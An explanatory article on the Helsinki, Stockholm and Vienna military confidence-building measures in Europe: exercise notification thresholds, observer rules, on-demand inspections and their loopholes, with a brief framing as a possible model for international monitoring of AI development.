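# Politically binding military confidence-building in Europe: the Stockholm and Vienna Documents and their use as a model for AI monitoring

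## Why the 1975 Helsinki measures were replaced

Confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs) are rules that make a state's military activity visible or predictable to other states without cutting its forces. They may require a government to announce large exercises weeks ahead or let foreign officers observe them. In September 1986 the thirty-five states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (now the OSCE), including the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted the Stockholm Document, a set of CSBMs for Europe that gave each state the right to send inspectors onto another's territory at short notice. The organization's members extended these measures in a series of Vienna Documents between 1990 and 2011. The documents are politically binding but are not treaties, and no parliament had to approve them before they took effect. Whether governments could monitor the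 development of advanced AI in the same way depends a good deal on how much of the European result came from this form of commitment and how much from conditions in Europe in the 1980s.

The Stockholm Document was Europe's second attempt at military confidence-building. Its negotiators were mostly trying to fix the shortcomings of the first, the Helsinki measures of 1975.

### The conference and its consensus rule

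The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), known since 1995 as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, began as a Soviet idea. *The Helsinki Process* (Fry 1993) traces it to February 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a fifty-year security treaty among European states, with the United States only an observer. Western governments refused. Leonid Brezhnev revived the idea in 1966, and NATO eventually accepted it on conditions listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986): full participation by the United States and Canada, a settlement over Berlin, human rights on the agenda, and separate talks on reducing forces in Central Europe. Every European state except Albania took part. The leaders signed the conference's concluding document, the Helsinki Final Act, on 1 August 1975.

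The conference took its decisions by consensus, which its 1973 rules define as the absence of any objection that a representative puts forward as an obstacle to the decision. There was no vote, and an objection from Malta counted for as much as one from the Soviet Union. Every government has agreed to a commitment made this way, but the commitment tends to be only as strong as the most reluctant government will accept, and that government can later block any attempt to strengthen it.

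Several governments were reluctant to take up military matters. Moscow chiefly wanted the West to accept the frontiers and political order that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe. According to Fry, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, was prepared to trade a strong position at the conference for Soviet concessions that he thought more important. The neutral and non-aligned states had the clearest interest in military content because the two alliances had left them out of the force-reduction talks. The CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), the agenda that all the participants settled on in advance, called for proposals on prior notice of major manoeuvres and on the exchange of observers, but only for a study of notice of troop movements.

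### What notice of an exercise is worth

An army gathering tanks, fuel and troops for an exercise looks much like one preparing to attack, and a neighbouring state may have only days to decide which it is seeing. It may mistake a harmless exercise for an attack and mobilise, or dismiss preparations for an attack as an exercise. The second mistake was a real risk, since Warsaw Pact troops had exercised in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, weeks before they invaded it.

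Notice helps with the first danger because a government that already knows the dates and purpose of an exercise has less cause for alarm. It helps with the second because, once states routinely announce large exercises, a large unannounced concentration of forces is itself a warning. Even a dishonest announcement gives other governments a place, a date and a number to compare with what their own satellites pick up. A third concern had less to do with surprise. In a paper on such measures, NATO officials wrote that the major sources of instability in Europe were the ambiguity of Soviet military activities and the Soviet habit of putting military pressure on other European states. An exercise on a neighbour's border can be used to intimidate, and notice makes that somewhat harder to deny.

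### What the Final Act asked for

The short military section of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) contains one firm rule. A state holding a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, counting any amphibious and airborne troops, would notify all other participating states at least 21 days before the start. The notice had to give the manoeuvre's general purpose, the states involved, the types and size of the forces, the area and the expected dates. A state that arranged a manoeuvre at shorter notice only had to tell the others as soon as possible.

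Everything else was optional. States would invite observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and the host decided how many came and under what conditions. States could also announce smaller manoeuvres and, "at their own discretion", major troop movements that were not manoeuvres. No state had a right to inspect anything or demand an explanation.

The notification rule covered manoeuvres anywhere on the European territory of most participants. But a state whose territory extended beyond Europe, chiefly the Soviet Union, had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant. Even there it was exempt if the strip also bordered a non-European state outside the conference. The rule therefore applied to all of West Germany but not to most of European Russia.

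The measures also had a weak legal basis. The Final Act was a political commitment, not a treaty, and the preamble to its military section added that the notification measure "rests upon a voluntary basis", even though the rule itself used the words "will notify".

The Helsinki measures got off to a slow start. An American diplomatic cable of about 1977, published on Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, reviewed the first year and a half. In its assessment, the Soviet Union had signed the Final Act before its foreign-affairs bureaucracy was ready to handle such measures, and the Soviet military, apparently cut out of the negotiations at the last minute, had delayed for six months until it reached a compromise with the foreign ministry. The Soviet Union had by then announced two exercises, and both could have been well under 25,000 troops. The account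 of Moscow's internal politics is guesswork from the outside, but the Soviet Union may have announced only exercises too small to require notice, which shows how little the rule might make a state disclose.

American officials also tried to avoid giving notice of Reforger, an exercise for which the United States flew large forces to Germany each autumn. Unredacted (2014) describes how they sought to class it as a "movement", because the Final Act left each state to decide whether to give notice of movements. Unredacted considers it unlikely that Washington gave notice of the 40,000-troop Reforger of 1983 either, but this is conjecture, as requests for the relevant cables were still unanswered.

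### ZAPAD-81

The measures faced their hardest test over Poland. From August 1980 the independent trade union Solidarity grew into a mass movement, and the Soviet Union pressed the Polish government to suppress it. In December 1980, Warsaw Pact staffs were preparing to send divisions into Poland under the name of an exercise. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, expected that the allies would probably announce the operation under the Final Act with less than the required 21 days' notice. The Final Act's clause on manoeuvres arranged at short notice would thus have provided cover for an intervention. The operation did not go ahead. Another Warsaw Pact exercise, Soyuz 81, followed in the spring, and the British government told Parliament that it had no evidence of more than 25,000 troops (Hansard, 1981). Eastern states had announced no manoeuvres in the period under review.

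Then, from 4 to 12 September 1981, the Soviet Union held ZAPAD-81 ("West 81") in the western part of its territory, and this time it announced the exercise. NATO's then-confidential *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) records that Moscow informed the other signatories on 14 August, exactly 21 days ahead, of manoeuvres in the Baltic Sea and in the Byelorussian and Baltic military districts. The notice left out the number of troops and the types of units. Western diplomats asked the Soviet foreign and defence ministries for these details but did not get them.

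According to the British government's account in Hansard (1982), the notice came "only in the most general terms" and Moscow invited no observers. For a public troop figure, the government relied on Soviet press reports, which suggested about 100,000 troops, four times the threshold.

Washington later formally accused the Soviet Union of this, in two versions. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 121* (1984), then secret, charged that the Soviet Union "did not provide the prenotification or other information required". The public fact sheet accompanying President Reagan's message to Congress nine days later (Reagan Library, 1984) instead alleged "inadequate notification". Read literally, only the public version fits what NATO had recorded in 1981. All of these accounts come from one side of the Cold War, but the core complaint is narrow, and any recipient of the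 notice could check it. The Final Act asked for numerical strength, and the notice gave none.

On the other points Moscow had broken no rule. Inviting observers was voluntary. The 250-kilometre limit was also open to argument, because the Byelorussian district reached well beyond it and the Final Act did not say how to count an exercise that lay partly inside the strip. Even over the missing numbers, other governments could only ask again and complain. A close reader of the Final Act could have predicted nearly all of this in 1975.

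### The Madrid mandate

By then the CSCE states were already debating better measures. Their second review meeting had opened in Madrid in November 1980, and France had proposed a European disarmament conference whose first phase would consist of confidence-building measures. The Soviet side had offered to widen the zone on its own territory if Western states extended theirs accordingly, the British government reported in July 1981. The Madrid meeting continued through ZAPAD-81 and the imposition of martial law in Poland in December 1981. It closed on 9 September 1983, during the crisis over the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner, according to *Report Madrid CSCE Review Meeting 1983* (1983) by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a United States government body that monitors the Helsinki commitments. The states agreed on a mandate to negotiate despite this crisis, which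 counts against the idea that such measures come only after relations have improved, although a mandate commits a government to much less than the measures themselves.

The mandate called a new conference in Stockholm. According to the U.S. Department of State, the mandate required the conference's measures to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable, and applicable to the whole of Europe.

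The mandate's requirements largely answered complaints about the Helsinki measures. The new measures had to be "militarily significant" because the old rule let a state exercise 24,000 troops, or move any number, without telling anyone. Ambassador Robert Barry, who led the American delegation in Stockholm, emphasised the second gap in his testimony on the result, in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986). He said that Helsinki had covered manoeuvres and exercises, and that the new rules would also cover concentrations of forces. "Politically binding" ended the "voluntary basis" without turning the measures into a treaty. "Verifiable" meant that other states should be able to check for themselves whether a notice was true, whereas in 1981 they had depended on the answers of two Moscow ministries. The last requirement replaced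 the 250-kilometre strip with all Soviet territory as far as the Ural Mountains. The mandate did not settle how verification would work, and that question occupied the Stockholm conference almost to its final weeks.

### Treaty terms and the sequence of documents

The term "politically binding" makes sense only in comparison with the usual terms for treaties. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. By signing it, a government's representative endorses the text and shows that the state means to join, usually without yet binding the state to carry out the terms. The state consents to be bound when it formally ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The obligations apply once the treaty enters into force, commonly after an agreed number of states have ratified it.

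Years can pass between signing and ratifying a treaty, and some treaties are never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979, and in 1981 Washington made clear that it would not ratify. Reagan's 1984 fact sheet therefore sorted Soviet conduct by date. Soviet encryption of missile-test data that impeded verification broke a legal obligation before 1981, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. After 1981 it broke only a political commitment. The fact sheet treated the ZAPAD-81 notice as a purely political matter from the start, but still used the word "violated".

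The documents in this line, beginning with the Final Act, are:

- 1975: Helsinki Final Act, 1 August; notice of manoeuvres above 25,000 troops.
- 1986: Stockholm Document, dated 19 September, though delegates stopped the conference clock and adopted it on the 22nd; inspection without right of refusal.
- 1990: Vienna Document 1990, 17 November; yearly exchange of data on forces, with visits to check it.
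- 1992: Vienna Document 1992, 4 March; zone of application extended to Central Asia.
- 1994: Vienna Document 1994, 28 November; exchange of information on defence planning.
- 1999: Vienna Document 1999, 16 November; a chapter on regional measures.
- 2011: Vienna Document 2011, 30 November; mostly technical updates.

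## Notification, forecasts and observers under the Stockholm Document

Paragraphs 29 to 62 of the Stockholm Document set out when a state had to tell others about its military activities and when it had to let them watch. The text begins with the notice due six weeks before an exercise, but a defence ministry had to forecast its largest exercises more than a year ahead and list all its notifiable exercises in a yearly calendar before it sent out detailed notices and invitations to observers.

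### Which activities a state had to announce

An exercise was notifiable if at any point it involved at least 13,000 troops, including support troops, or at least 300 battle tanks. These forces also had to be organised into a division, or at least two brigades or regiments, and exercise in the field under one operational command. Ambassador Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that this "structural parameter" made the accord more verifiable. He did not explain why, but analysts can probably recognise a division's vehicles in a satellite photograph much more reliably than they can count its soldiers.

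For amphibious landings and parachute drops the threshold was only 3,000 troops, presumably because such forces can seize a port or an airfield in the first hours of a war. Aircraft and ships were covered only as part of these activities, so a purely naval or air exercise needed no notice, however large. The host of a land exercise had to include air forces in its notice if it expected them to fly 200 or more sorties, not counting helicopters.

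The Stockholm rules also covered troop movements, which the Final Act had left to each state's discretion. A state now had to announce the arrival of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks from outside the zone of application, or their concentration within it. Blackwill and Legro (1989), in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, point out that this did not cover the Soviet Union's twice-yearly rotation of conscripts into Eastern Europe, which involved some 125,000 men. The Soviet Union did not have to announce the rotation because the recruits travelled as individuals, without their equipment, and dispersed on arrival. Blackwill and Legro still thought it could be a cover for adding troops, since Western governments could not always tell quickly whether the outgoing conscripts had left.

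The state on whose territory an activity took place was responsible for giving notice of it, even if none of its own soldiers took part. West Germany therefore had to give notice of American exercises on its soil, although the United States had to do so too if its contingent reached the threshold.

### Forecast, calendar and notice

By 15 November each year, a state had to tell all the others about any notifiable activity of more than 40,000 troops that it planned for the calendar year after next. This forecast gave only the activity's purpose, approximate dates and duration, area, size and the states involved. Because the deadline was the same for the whole calendar year, the "two-year" forecast came about thirteen and a half months before an exercise in early January and about twenty-five months before one in December.

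The annual calendar was due on the same date and covered all notifiable activities in the following year. For each one, the state named the exercise and gave its purpose, area, duration, expected number of troops, level of command, and the number and type of divisions. It also gave a 14-day period within which the exercise would start. A state could correct an entry until it gave notice of the exercise. It could also add an exercise it had left out, if it told the other states as soon as possible and kept such additions "as few as possible".

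States exchanged their calendars through diplomatic channels. In December 1986 a British minister told Parliament that each state could decide whether to publish its calendar, and he released Britain's for 1987 (Hansard, 1986). Its first entry was a field training exercise called Cold Winter.

The formal notice followed at least 42 days before the start, twice the Final Act's period. NATO had asked for 45 days. More important than the extra three weeks was the agreed form, which left much less room for a notice like the one for ZAPAD-81. For a land exercise, the host had to state:

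- the total number of troops, and the number from each state;
- the number and type of divisions;
- the tanks, the anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles, and the artillery of 100 mm calibre or above;
- the helicopters by category, and the planned sorties and purpose of other aircraft;
- the area, with geographic features and co-ordinates, and the dates and tactical purpose of each phase.

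The host still did not have to name the divisions taking part. It could report that two tank divisions were exercising near Minsk, for example, without identifying them. Barry told Congress that NATO states had routinely named the divisions since 1975 and that his delegation could not get the Soviet side to accept the practice.

### Observers

The host had to invite observers from every other participating state if an exercise involved at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or parachute drop, and had to send the invitations when it sent the notice. NATO had wanted observers at all notifiable activities. Under the compromise, the host had to give other governments detailed notice of an exercise with between 13,000 and 17,000 troops but did not have to invite observers.

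The copy of the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) in the European history archive CVCE misprints the threshold as 7,000. The copies from the U.S. Department of State and the congressional hearing both have 17,000, and a threshold of 7,000 would make little sense because an exercise of that size did not normally require notice.

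Each invited state could send up to two observers, military or civilian, and had 21 days to reply. If it did not reply in time, the host could assume that it would send none. The host paid for board, lodging and transport in the exercise area. It opened the programme with a briefing and a map, briefed the observers again every day, and let them see the main combat units of the participating divisions first-hand. Observers could stay from when the exercise reached the threshold until it fell below it for the last time.

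Observers were to confirm that the exercise was not threatening and that it matched the notice. The host kept considerable control over how they did this. They followed its guides, used their own binoculars only after it had examined and approved them, and had no right to see restricted locations. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Wants East, West at Exercises* reported that NATO had proposed during the negotiations that observers be able to talk to commanders and soldiers of all ranks. The final text promised visits to some units and conversations with their commanders and troops only "whenever possible".

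### The two bans

Most of these paragraphs required states to disclose information, but paragraphs 60 and 61 prohibited certain exercises. A state could not hold a notifiable activity of more than 40,000 troops unless it had entered it in the annual calendar by 15 November of the year before. If the activity involved more than 75,000 troops, the state must also have announced it in the two-year forecast. A state that planned a 60,000-troop exercise too late for the forecast could therefore still hold it, as long as it met the calendar deadline.

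Neither rule set a maximum size. Since 1979 the Soviet Union had proposed prohibiting exercises above 40,000 to 50,000 troops. In June 1986 it offered to allow one exercise of more than 40,000 every third year, but NATO was not interested. Large exercises mattered more to NATO, which held two or three a year, than to the Warsaw Pact, which had held five since 1980 by Blackwill and Legro's count. American troops had to practise crossing the Atlantic, collecting their equipment and joining allied armies in the field. The 1987 exercise for this, Certain Strike, involved 78,000 soldiers. Washington also worried that Western governments, faced with ambiguous signs of an attack, might delay their own preparations to avoid breaking a limit.

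Blackwill and Legro found this second worry unconvincing, since Western intelligence would probably see whether the Warsaw Pact had broken the limit first. They thought a cap on size might even suit NATO, which was already planning smaller exercises for its own reasons. They rejected the other limits Eastern governments had proposed, on the number, timing, duration and location of exercises, because each would have hampered NATO's training more than the Warsaw Pact's.

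The bans made large exercises hard to improvise. If they had applied to ZAPAD-81, which involved roughly 100,000 troops, the Soviet Union would have had to forecast it by 15 November 1979, nine months before the strikes that produced Solidarity. If Soviet planners had already decided on the exercise by then, the rule would not have stopped them, but the other states would have known that the plan predated the crisis. If they had decided on it only after the strikes, they could not have held it on that scale within the rules.

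The bans needed a transitional arrangement because no state could have forecast its 1987 exercises in 1985. An annex allowed activities with more than 75,000 troops in 1987 if the state had listed them in its first calendar, due by 15 December 1986. Certain Strike depended on this exception, as did a Franco-German exercise the same year with some 80,000 troops.

### One exercise, step by step

Suppose a government plans an exercise for 45,000 troops on its own territory, to begin on 18 September 1989. By 15 November 1987, 22 months before the start, it must send the other thirty-four states a forecast giving the purpose, area, size and approximate dates. By 15 November 1988 it enters the exercise in its calendar for 1989 and gives 11 to 24 September as the period in which it will start. The detailed notice and the invitations to observers must go out by 7 August 1989. If the government sends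 the invitations that day, replies are due by 28 August. Up to 68 observers may come, and they must be in position before their programme begins.

If the planners change its size, some of these duties drop away:

| Forces in the exercise | Forecast, by 15 November 1987 | Calendar, by 15 November 1988 | Notice, by 7 August 1989 | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 troops | Required, or the exercise is banned | Required, or the exercise is banned | Yes | Yes |
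| 45,000 troops | Required if already planned | Required, or the exercise is banned | Yes | Yes |
| 30,000 troops | No | Required, late entry possible | Yes | Yes |
| 15,000 troops | No | Required, late entry possible | Yes | No |
| 12,000 troops with 320 tanks | No | Required, late entry possible | Yes | No |
| 12,000 troops with 200 tanks | No | No | No | No |
| 4,000 troops in a parachute drop | No | Required, late entry possible | Yes | No |

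Thresholds of this kind give planners a reason to stay just below them. A ministry that wanted to stay flexible would plan for 40,000 troops rather than 41,000, and one that did not want foreign observers would stop at 16,900. It could also divide a large exercise into several smaller ones, since the rules counted troops under a single operational command. In September 1988 NATO held five exercises in West Germany, which counted separately but involved some 240,000 soldiers in total. Blackwill and Legro thought that a cluster of exercises just under a limit would itself alert other governments. That is plausible for a sudden cluster in a crisis, but less so for one that recurs every autumn.

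### Exercises without warning to the troops

Paragraph 32 made an exception for activities "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved". A state could notify the others of these alert exercises when the troops began to move, instead of 42 days ahead, and had to invite observers only if the activity lasted more than 72 hours.

Barry cited this exception when members of Congress asked him about loopholes in the document. He explained that the West itself had asked for it, to allow the readiness training needed to protect against surprise attack. An army that may have to fight without warning has to practise turning out without warning, and troops would probably hear of an exercise if thirty-four foreign governments had been notified six weeks earlier. Britain expected to use the exception from the start. When it published its calendar for 1988, the government told Parliament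 that it would follow paragraph 32 for exercises without advance notice (Hansard 1987).

The exception was weak because it depended on what the troops knew, not on what their government had planned. A general staff could prepare an exercise for a year, keep it from the units, and notify other states on the morning it began. Those states had no practical way to find out who had known. They could request an inspection, but inspectors can count tanks and soldiers more easily than they can establish when a regimental commander first heard of his orders. The host also did not have to invite observers for the first three days, which would matter most in a surprise attack.

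The text is also unclear on whether the two bans applied to alert exercises. Both covered activities "subject to prior notification". An alert exercise could be read as belonging to that category and exempt only from the 42-day deadline, in which case an unforecast alert of 80,000 troops was forbidden. It could also be read as falling outside both bans because it needed no prior notice, in which case its size was unlimited. When four Warsaw Pact states proposed a 40,000-troop limit on exercises in 1989, they specified that it should include alerts, which suggests that they did not assume it would. Russia later made heavy use of the exception for alerts.

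### The first year

The rules took effect on 1 January 1987, although exercises that began in the first 42 days still came under the Final Act. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reported that states had given notice of nearly 60 exercises that year, from Norway to Turkey, and that about a third involved more than 17,000 troops and were therefore open to observers.

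Another source supports the figure for observed exercises. A British defence minister counted eight Warsaw Pact and nine NATO exercises open to observers in 1987, and said that Finland had only just become the first neutral state to host observers (Hansard, 1988). The total of nearly 60 is less certain. Blackwill and Legro found only 66 announced exercises by the two alliances in 1987 and 1988 together, 36 by the Warsaw Pact and 30 by NATO. Neutral states are unlikely to account for such a large difference. The newspaper did not explain its figure, but it may have counted calendar entries, including some exercises that states later cancelled or merged.

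On either count, Eastern governments were announcing far more exercises than before. The Warsaw Pact had given notice of only 28 from 1975 to 1986. The lower threshold probably explains much of the increase. Blackwill and Legro also considered the possibility that Moscow had inflated the number to advertise its new openness. American officials claimed to have some evidence that the Warsaw Pact had grouped unrelated activities so that they would be large enough to announce.

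NATO officers told the Los Angeles Times that they were satisfied with their visits. About 30 of them had watched nine Warsaw Pact exercises between April and October. A West German officer said that they had learned little new about Warsaw Pact forces, but that the hosts had carried out the agreement fully and without arguments. The Polish army was the most co-operative, while the Soviet army kept strictly to the text and pointed out its command posts without letting anyone in. NATO hosts let Eastern observers into NATO command posts for map briefings.

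In 1988 Moscow was saying that its exercises would increasingly reflect a defensive doctrine, a claim that observers could check. That autumn the only defensive action Western observers saw was at one fortified position, which the attackers overran against little resistance.

Much training still required no notice. Blackwill and Legro put a Soviet division at 11,500 to 12,500 men, just under the 13,000 threshold, and concluded that the Warsaw Pact could hold division-level exercises without announcing them. That slightly overstates the gap, since a division with 300 tanks in the field was notifiable whatever its manpower. But the Soviet Union planned to cut some of its exercises in Eastern Europe to 13,000 troops or fewer in the autumn of 1989, supposedly because it was withdrawing forces from the region, so most of those would no longer need notice. Blackwill and Legro recommended a lower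 threshold and more inspections rather than limits on size, and the Vienna Documents later lowered the threshold.

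## Inspection on demand, step by step

Observers went only to exercises that the host had announced, so they were of little use when a government gathered a large force without telling anyone. To cover that case, paragraphs 63 to 98 of the Stockholm Document gave every participating state the right to send a small team, at 36 hours' notice, to an area of its choosing on another state's territory.

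Paragraph 64 recognised that national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors) could also help check compliance, but few of the thirty-five states had any. In written answers to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe before the conference ended, Barry said Washington thought inspection essential mainly because it was the only method of verification open to all the participants.

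### From request to report

A state could request an inspection wherever in the zone of application it doubted that another state was complying. Remacle (1988), in *L'inspection sur place, ou la transparence des relations internationales*, notes that the conference set up no body to receive such requests, so they went from one government to another through diplomatic channels. A request had to state:

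- the reasons for it;
- the co-ordinates of the area to be inspected, called the specified area;
- the preferred point of entry, and how the team would travel to it and on to the area;
- where in the area the inspection would begin;
- whether the team would work from the ground, from the air or both, and in what kind of aircraft;
- whose land vehicles it would use;
- the details the host needed to issue visas.

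The specified area could be no larger than an army-level exercise would need. The document gave no figure for this limit, but an army here means a formation of several divisions, so the area could be large.

The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let the team into the country within 36 hours of it. Other states had to help the team pass through their territory. The inspection had to end within 48 hours of the team's arrival in the specified area, so a host could not shorten it by delaying the team on the way there, although the delay might give it time to move troops.

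Suppose that Norway learns early on a Monday that Soviet tanks are gathering on the Kola Peninsula, near its border, and that Moscow has announced nothing. At the slowest pace the rules allowed, and with a six-hour journey from the point of entry, the inspection would run like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | Norway sends its request to Moscow |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | Deadline for the Soviet reply |
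| Tuesday, 20:00 | Deadline for letting the team into the country |
| Wednesday, 02:00 | The team reaches the specified area |
| Friday, 02:00 | The inspection ends |

Norway would have its answer less than four days after asking. *Europe Security Pact Approved* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) also reported that the host had to provide an aircraft within 12 hours, but the adopted text contains no such deadline.

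All the participating states learned promptly of the request and the reply, and after the inspection the inspecting state had to send each of them a report. This made inspections useful even to a government that already knew the facts from its satellites. Governments rarely like to publish satellite photographs, because they show how good the cameras are, and other governments may not trust them anyway. An inspector's report revealed no such secrets, and its readers knew that the host's own officers had been present throughout.

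### No right to refuse

Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that mandatory inspection "without the right of refusal" was perhaps the most significant new measure. Paragraph 71 required the host to "reply in the affirmative" within the time allowed, unless the request exceeded its quota, and under paragraph 72 a dispute over whether the reasons for the request were valid could not "prevent or delay" the inspection.

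Under paragraph 72 of the Stockholm Document, the two governments could dispute the reasons for an inspection, but the dispute could not delay it. Without this rule, the duty to accept inspections would have been much weaker, because the host could have agreed in principle and then contested the evidence for two weeks while the troops finished their exercise and went home. The requesting state had to give reasons, but it did not have to prove them, and no third party judged them. A government with a weak case risked some embarrassment and used up its one inspection of that country for the year.

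The rules still gave a reluctant host some ways to hinder an inspection. The host chose the point of entry, which "should" be as close as possible to the specified area. An inspection prevented by force majeure, an event beyond the parties' control, did not count towards the quota, but the document neither defined force majeure nor assigned anyone to judge whether it had occurred. Paragraph 72 also covered only disputes about the reasons for a request, so an argument about which aircraft to use might have delayed inspection from the air for some time. Inspectors could still have started on the ground, since the host had to supply cross-country vehicles.

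### Closed sites and escorts

Inside the specified area the inspectors had a right to "access, entry and unobstructed survey", but they could not enter military or other defence installations, places to which access was normally denied or restricted, or any warship, military vehicle or aircraft. They could therefore count the tanks in a field but not look inside them, and they had no right to go into barracks. The Vienna Document 1990 later introduced evaluation visits to units at their home bases.

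In late August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the conference that his country would accept inspections, but not over restricted military areas. Without further conditions, this exception would have made inspection almost worthless, because a general staff could have declared any training ground restricted. Paragraph 74 kept the exception but limited its use. Restricted areas had to be as few and as small as possible, and a state could not close terrain where notifiable activities could take place, apart from certain installations that should themselves be as small as possible. The rules for observers did not limit restricted areas in this way. But "as small as possible" set no measurable limit, and the host decided on the spot what it meant. If an escort stopped the team at the edge of a wood, the inspectors could only put the incident in their report.

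A team had at most four inspectors, who could split into two groups. The host's representatives accompanied them whenever they were in a vehicle or an aircraft. The inspectors had diplomatic immunity. They could bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, which mattered to the Americans. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that at a Warsaw Pact exercise in 1979 the hosts had given Western visitors binoculars that would not focus. But the team relied on the host's equipment for communications, so it had to assume that the host could listen in.

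An inspection covered all the forces in the area, including foreign ones. A British team in East Germany could inspect the Soviet divisions there as well as the East German army. Inspectors could also examine American and Canadian troops in Europe, although those countries' home territory lay outside the zone of application.

### Whose aircraft

A team in a jeep can see little of an area large enough for several divisions, so most of the value of an inspection came from the flight. A host that supplied the aircraft and crew could send an old machine with small windows, claim engine trouble near something it wanted to hide, or fly somewhere else. But the host also worried that a foreign aircraft might carry cameras and sensors it could not check.

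The United States first wanted inspectors to use their own state's aircraft, but Moscow's August offer required Soviet aircraft. By early September Western diplomats were warning that this difference could prevent an agreement, because NATO feared that a host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). NATO's compromise was an aircraft from a neutral state such as Sweden, Austria or Switzerland, with one navigator from the Soviet air force and another from the inspecting state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* (1986).

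The East rejected neutral aircraft. On 17 September, two days before the official end of the conference, the New York Times reported that Washington was prepared to accept inspection in Soviet aircraft. Members of Congress suspected that this leak had lost the West the neutral option. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the leak was damaging and had an immediate and visible effect on the other side, but he did not think secrecy would have changed the result. The Eastern position had hardened a couple of days earlier, and he believed the East planned to refuse to draft anything on neutral aircraft until time ran out. Without the leak, he thought, the West might have won better conditions on other points. Barry had an interest in defending the outcome he had negotiated, but it would have been easier for him to blame the leak for the failure.

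Paragraph 89 of the final text left the two states to choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement", and later paragraphs allowed for an aircraft and crew from the inspecting state. Barry nevertheless told Congress that inspectors would use the host's aircraft. He was probably right in practice, because the host could refuse any other. When American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk in 1987, they travelled in a Soviet helicopter and jeep.

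NATO therefore depended on the conditions attached to the flight. The aircraft had to give the team a continuous view of the ground. The inspectors chose the route, speed and altitude within the specified area and filed them in a flight plan. They could depart from the plan for a closer look if flight safety, air traffic and the restricted areas allowed it. A host's representative passed their instructions to the crew. One inspector could check the navigation instruments and the crew's charts at any time, so a pilot could not easily take the team to the wrong place. Inspectors in the air and on the ground could return to the area as often as they liked within the 48 hours. Barry still thought that neutral aircraft would have been more credible.

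### Three visits a year

A state did not have to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state, though it could choose to. Akhromeyev had offered two a year and NATO had asked for five. The INF Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, went much further. According to Remacle, it allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, with as little as 16 hours' notice and as many as 30 inspectors on some visits.

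The quota applied to each state's territory, and the Soviet Union, with several million square kilometres in the zone, had the same quota as Luxembourg. Soviet troops stationed in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary came under those countries' quotas. Western and neutral states could therefore in principle inspect Soviet forces up to fifteen times a year, but only three times on Soviet soil.

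Three 48-hour visits take up 144 of the 8,760 hours in a year, about 1.6 per cent. For the rest of the year, a host could be certain that it did not have to admit an inspector anywhere on its territory. During the 144 hours, inspectors would see only the areas they had named.

### Why the place and time had to come from elsewhere

In a simple model, such visits would achieve little if states chose them at random. Suppose a government holds one secret 14-day exercise a year, and its territory divides into 20 areas, each the largest that an inspecting state may specify. Three other states each send a team for two days to a random area on a random date, and any team in the right area during the exercise recognises it.

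A two-day visit overlaps a 14-day exercise if it begins within a 16-day window, so the chance of choosing a suitable date is 16/365, or 4.4 per cent. The chance of also choosing the right area is one-twentieth of that, or about 0.22 per cent. With three independent visits, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0022)³, or about 0.7 per cent. If the government held its secret exercise every year, inspectors would find it about once every 150 years on average.

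Knowing either the area or the dates improves the odds a good deal, but only both together make inspection reliable:

| What the inspecting states know beforehand | Calculation | Chance of finding the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the area nor the dates | 1 − (1 − 16/7,300)³ | 0.7% |
| The area only | 1 − (1 − 16/365)³ | 13% |
| The dates only, with each team sent to a different area | 3/20 | 15% |
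| Both | one visit is enough | near 100% |

The figure of 20 areas is an assumption. More areas would make a blind search even less likely to succeed, while for a country small enough to fit into a single area the chance is 13 per cent. The model also overstates the chance of success, because it assumes that a host with 36 hours' warning hides nothing.

Inspecting states therefore needed satellites, intercepted radio traffic, embassy reports or some other warning to tell them where and when to go. If *s* is the chance that such sources detect the exercise in time, and *q* the chance that a visit is still available, the chance of catching the exercise is roughly *s* × *q*. With *s* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.9, this is 63 per cent, about ninety times the chance in the blind search. Better inspection procedures could not raise it above *s*. A state without its own satellites had to depend on tips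 from states that had them, or watch its neighbours closely by other means.

The requirement that inspectors arrive "in time" is also strict. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that Washington could decide within a few hours to request an inspection. If the decision takes four hours, entry 36 and the journey to the area six, the inspectors arrive 46 hours after the first warning. That is soon enough for a 14-day exercise unless the warning comes very late. For a 72-hour alert exercise, the longest that a state could hold without inviting observers, the warning would have to come within 26 hours of the start for inspectors to arrive before it ended.

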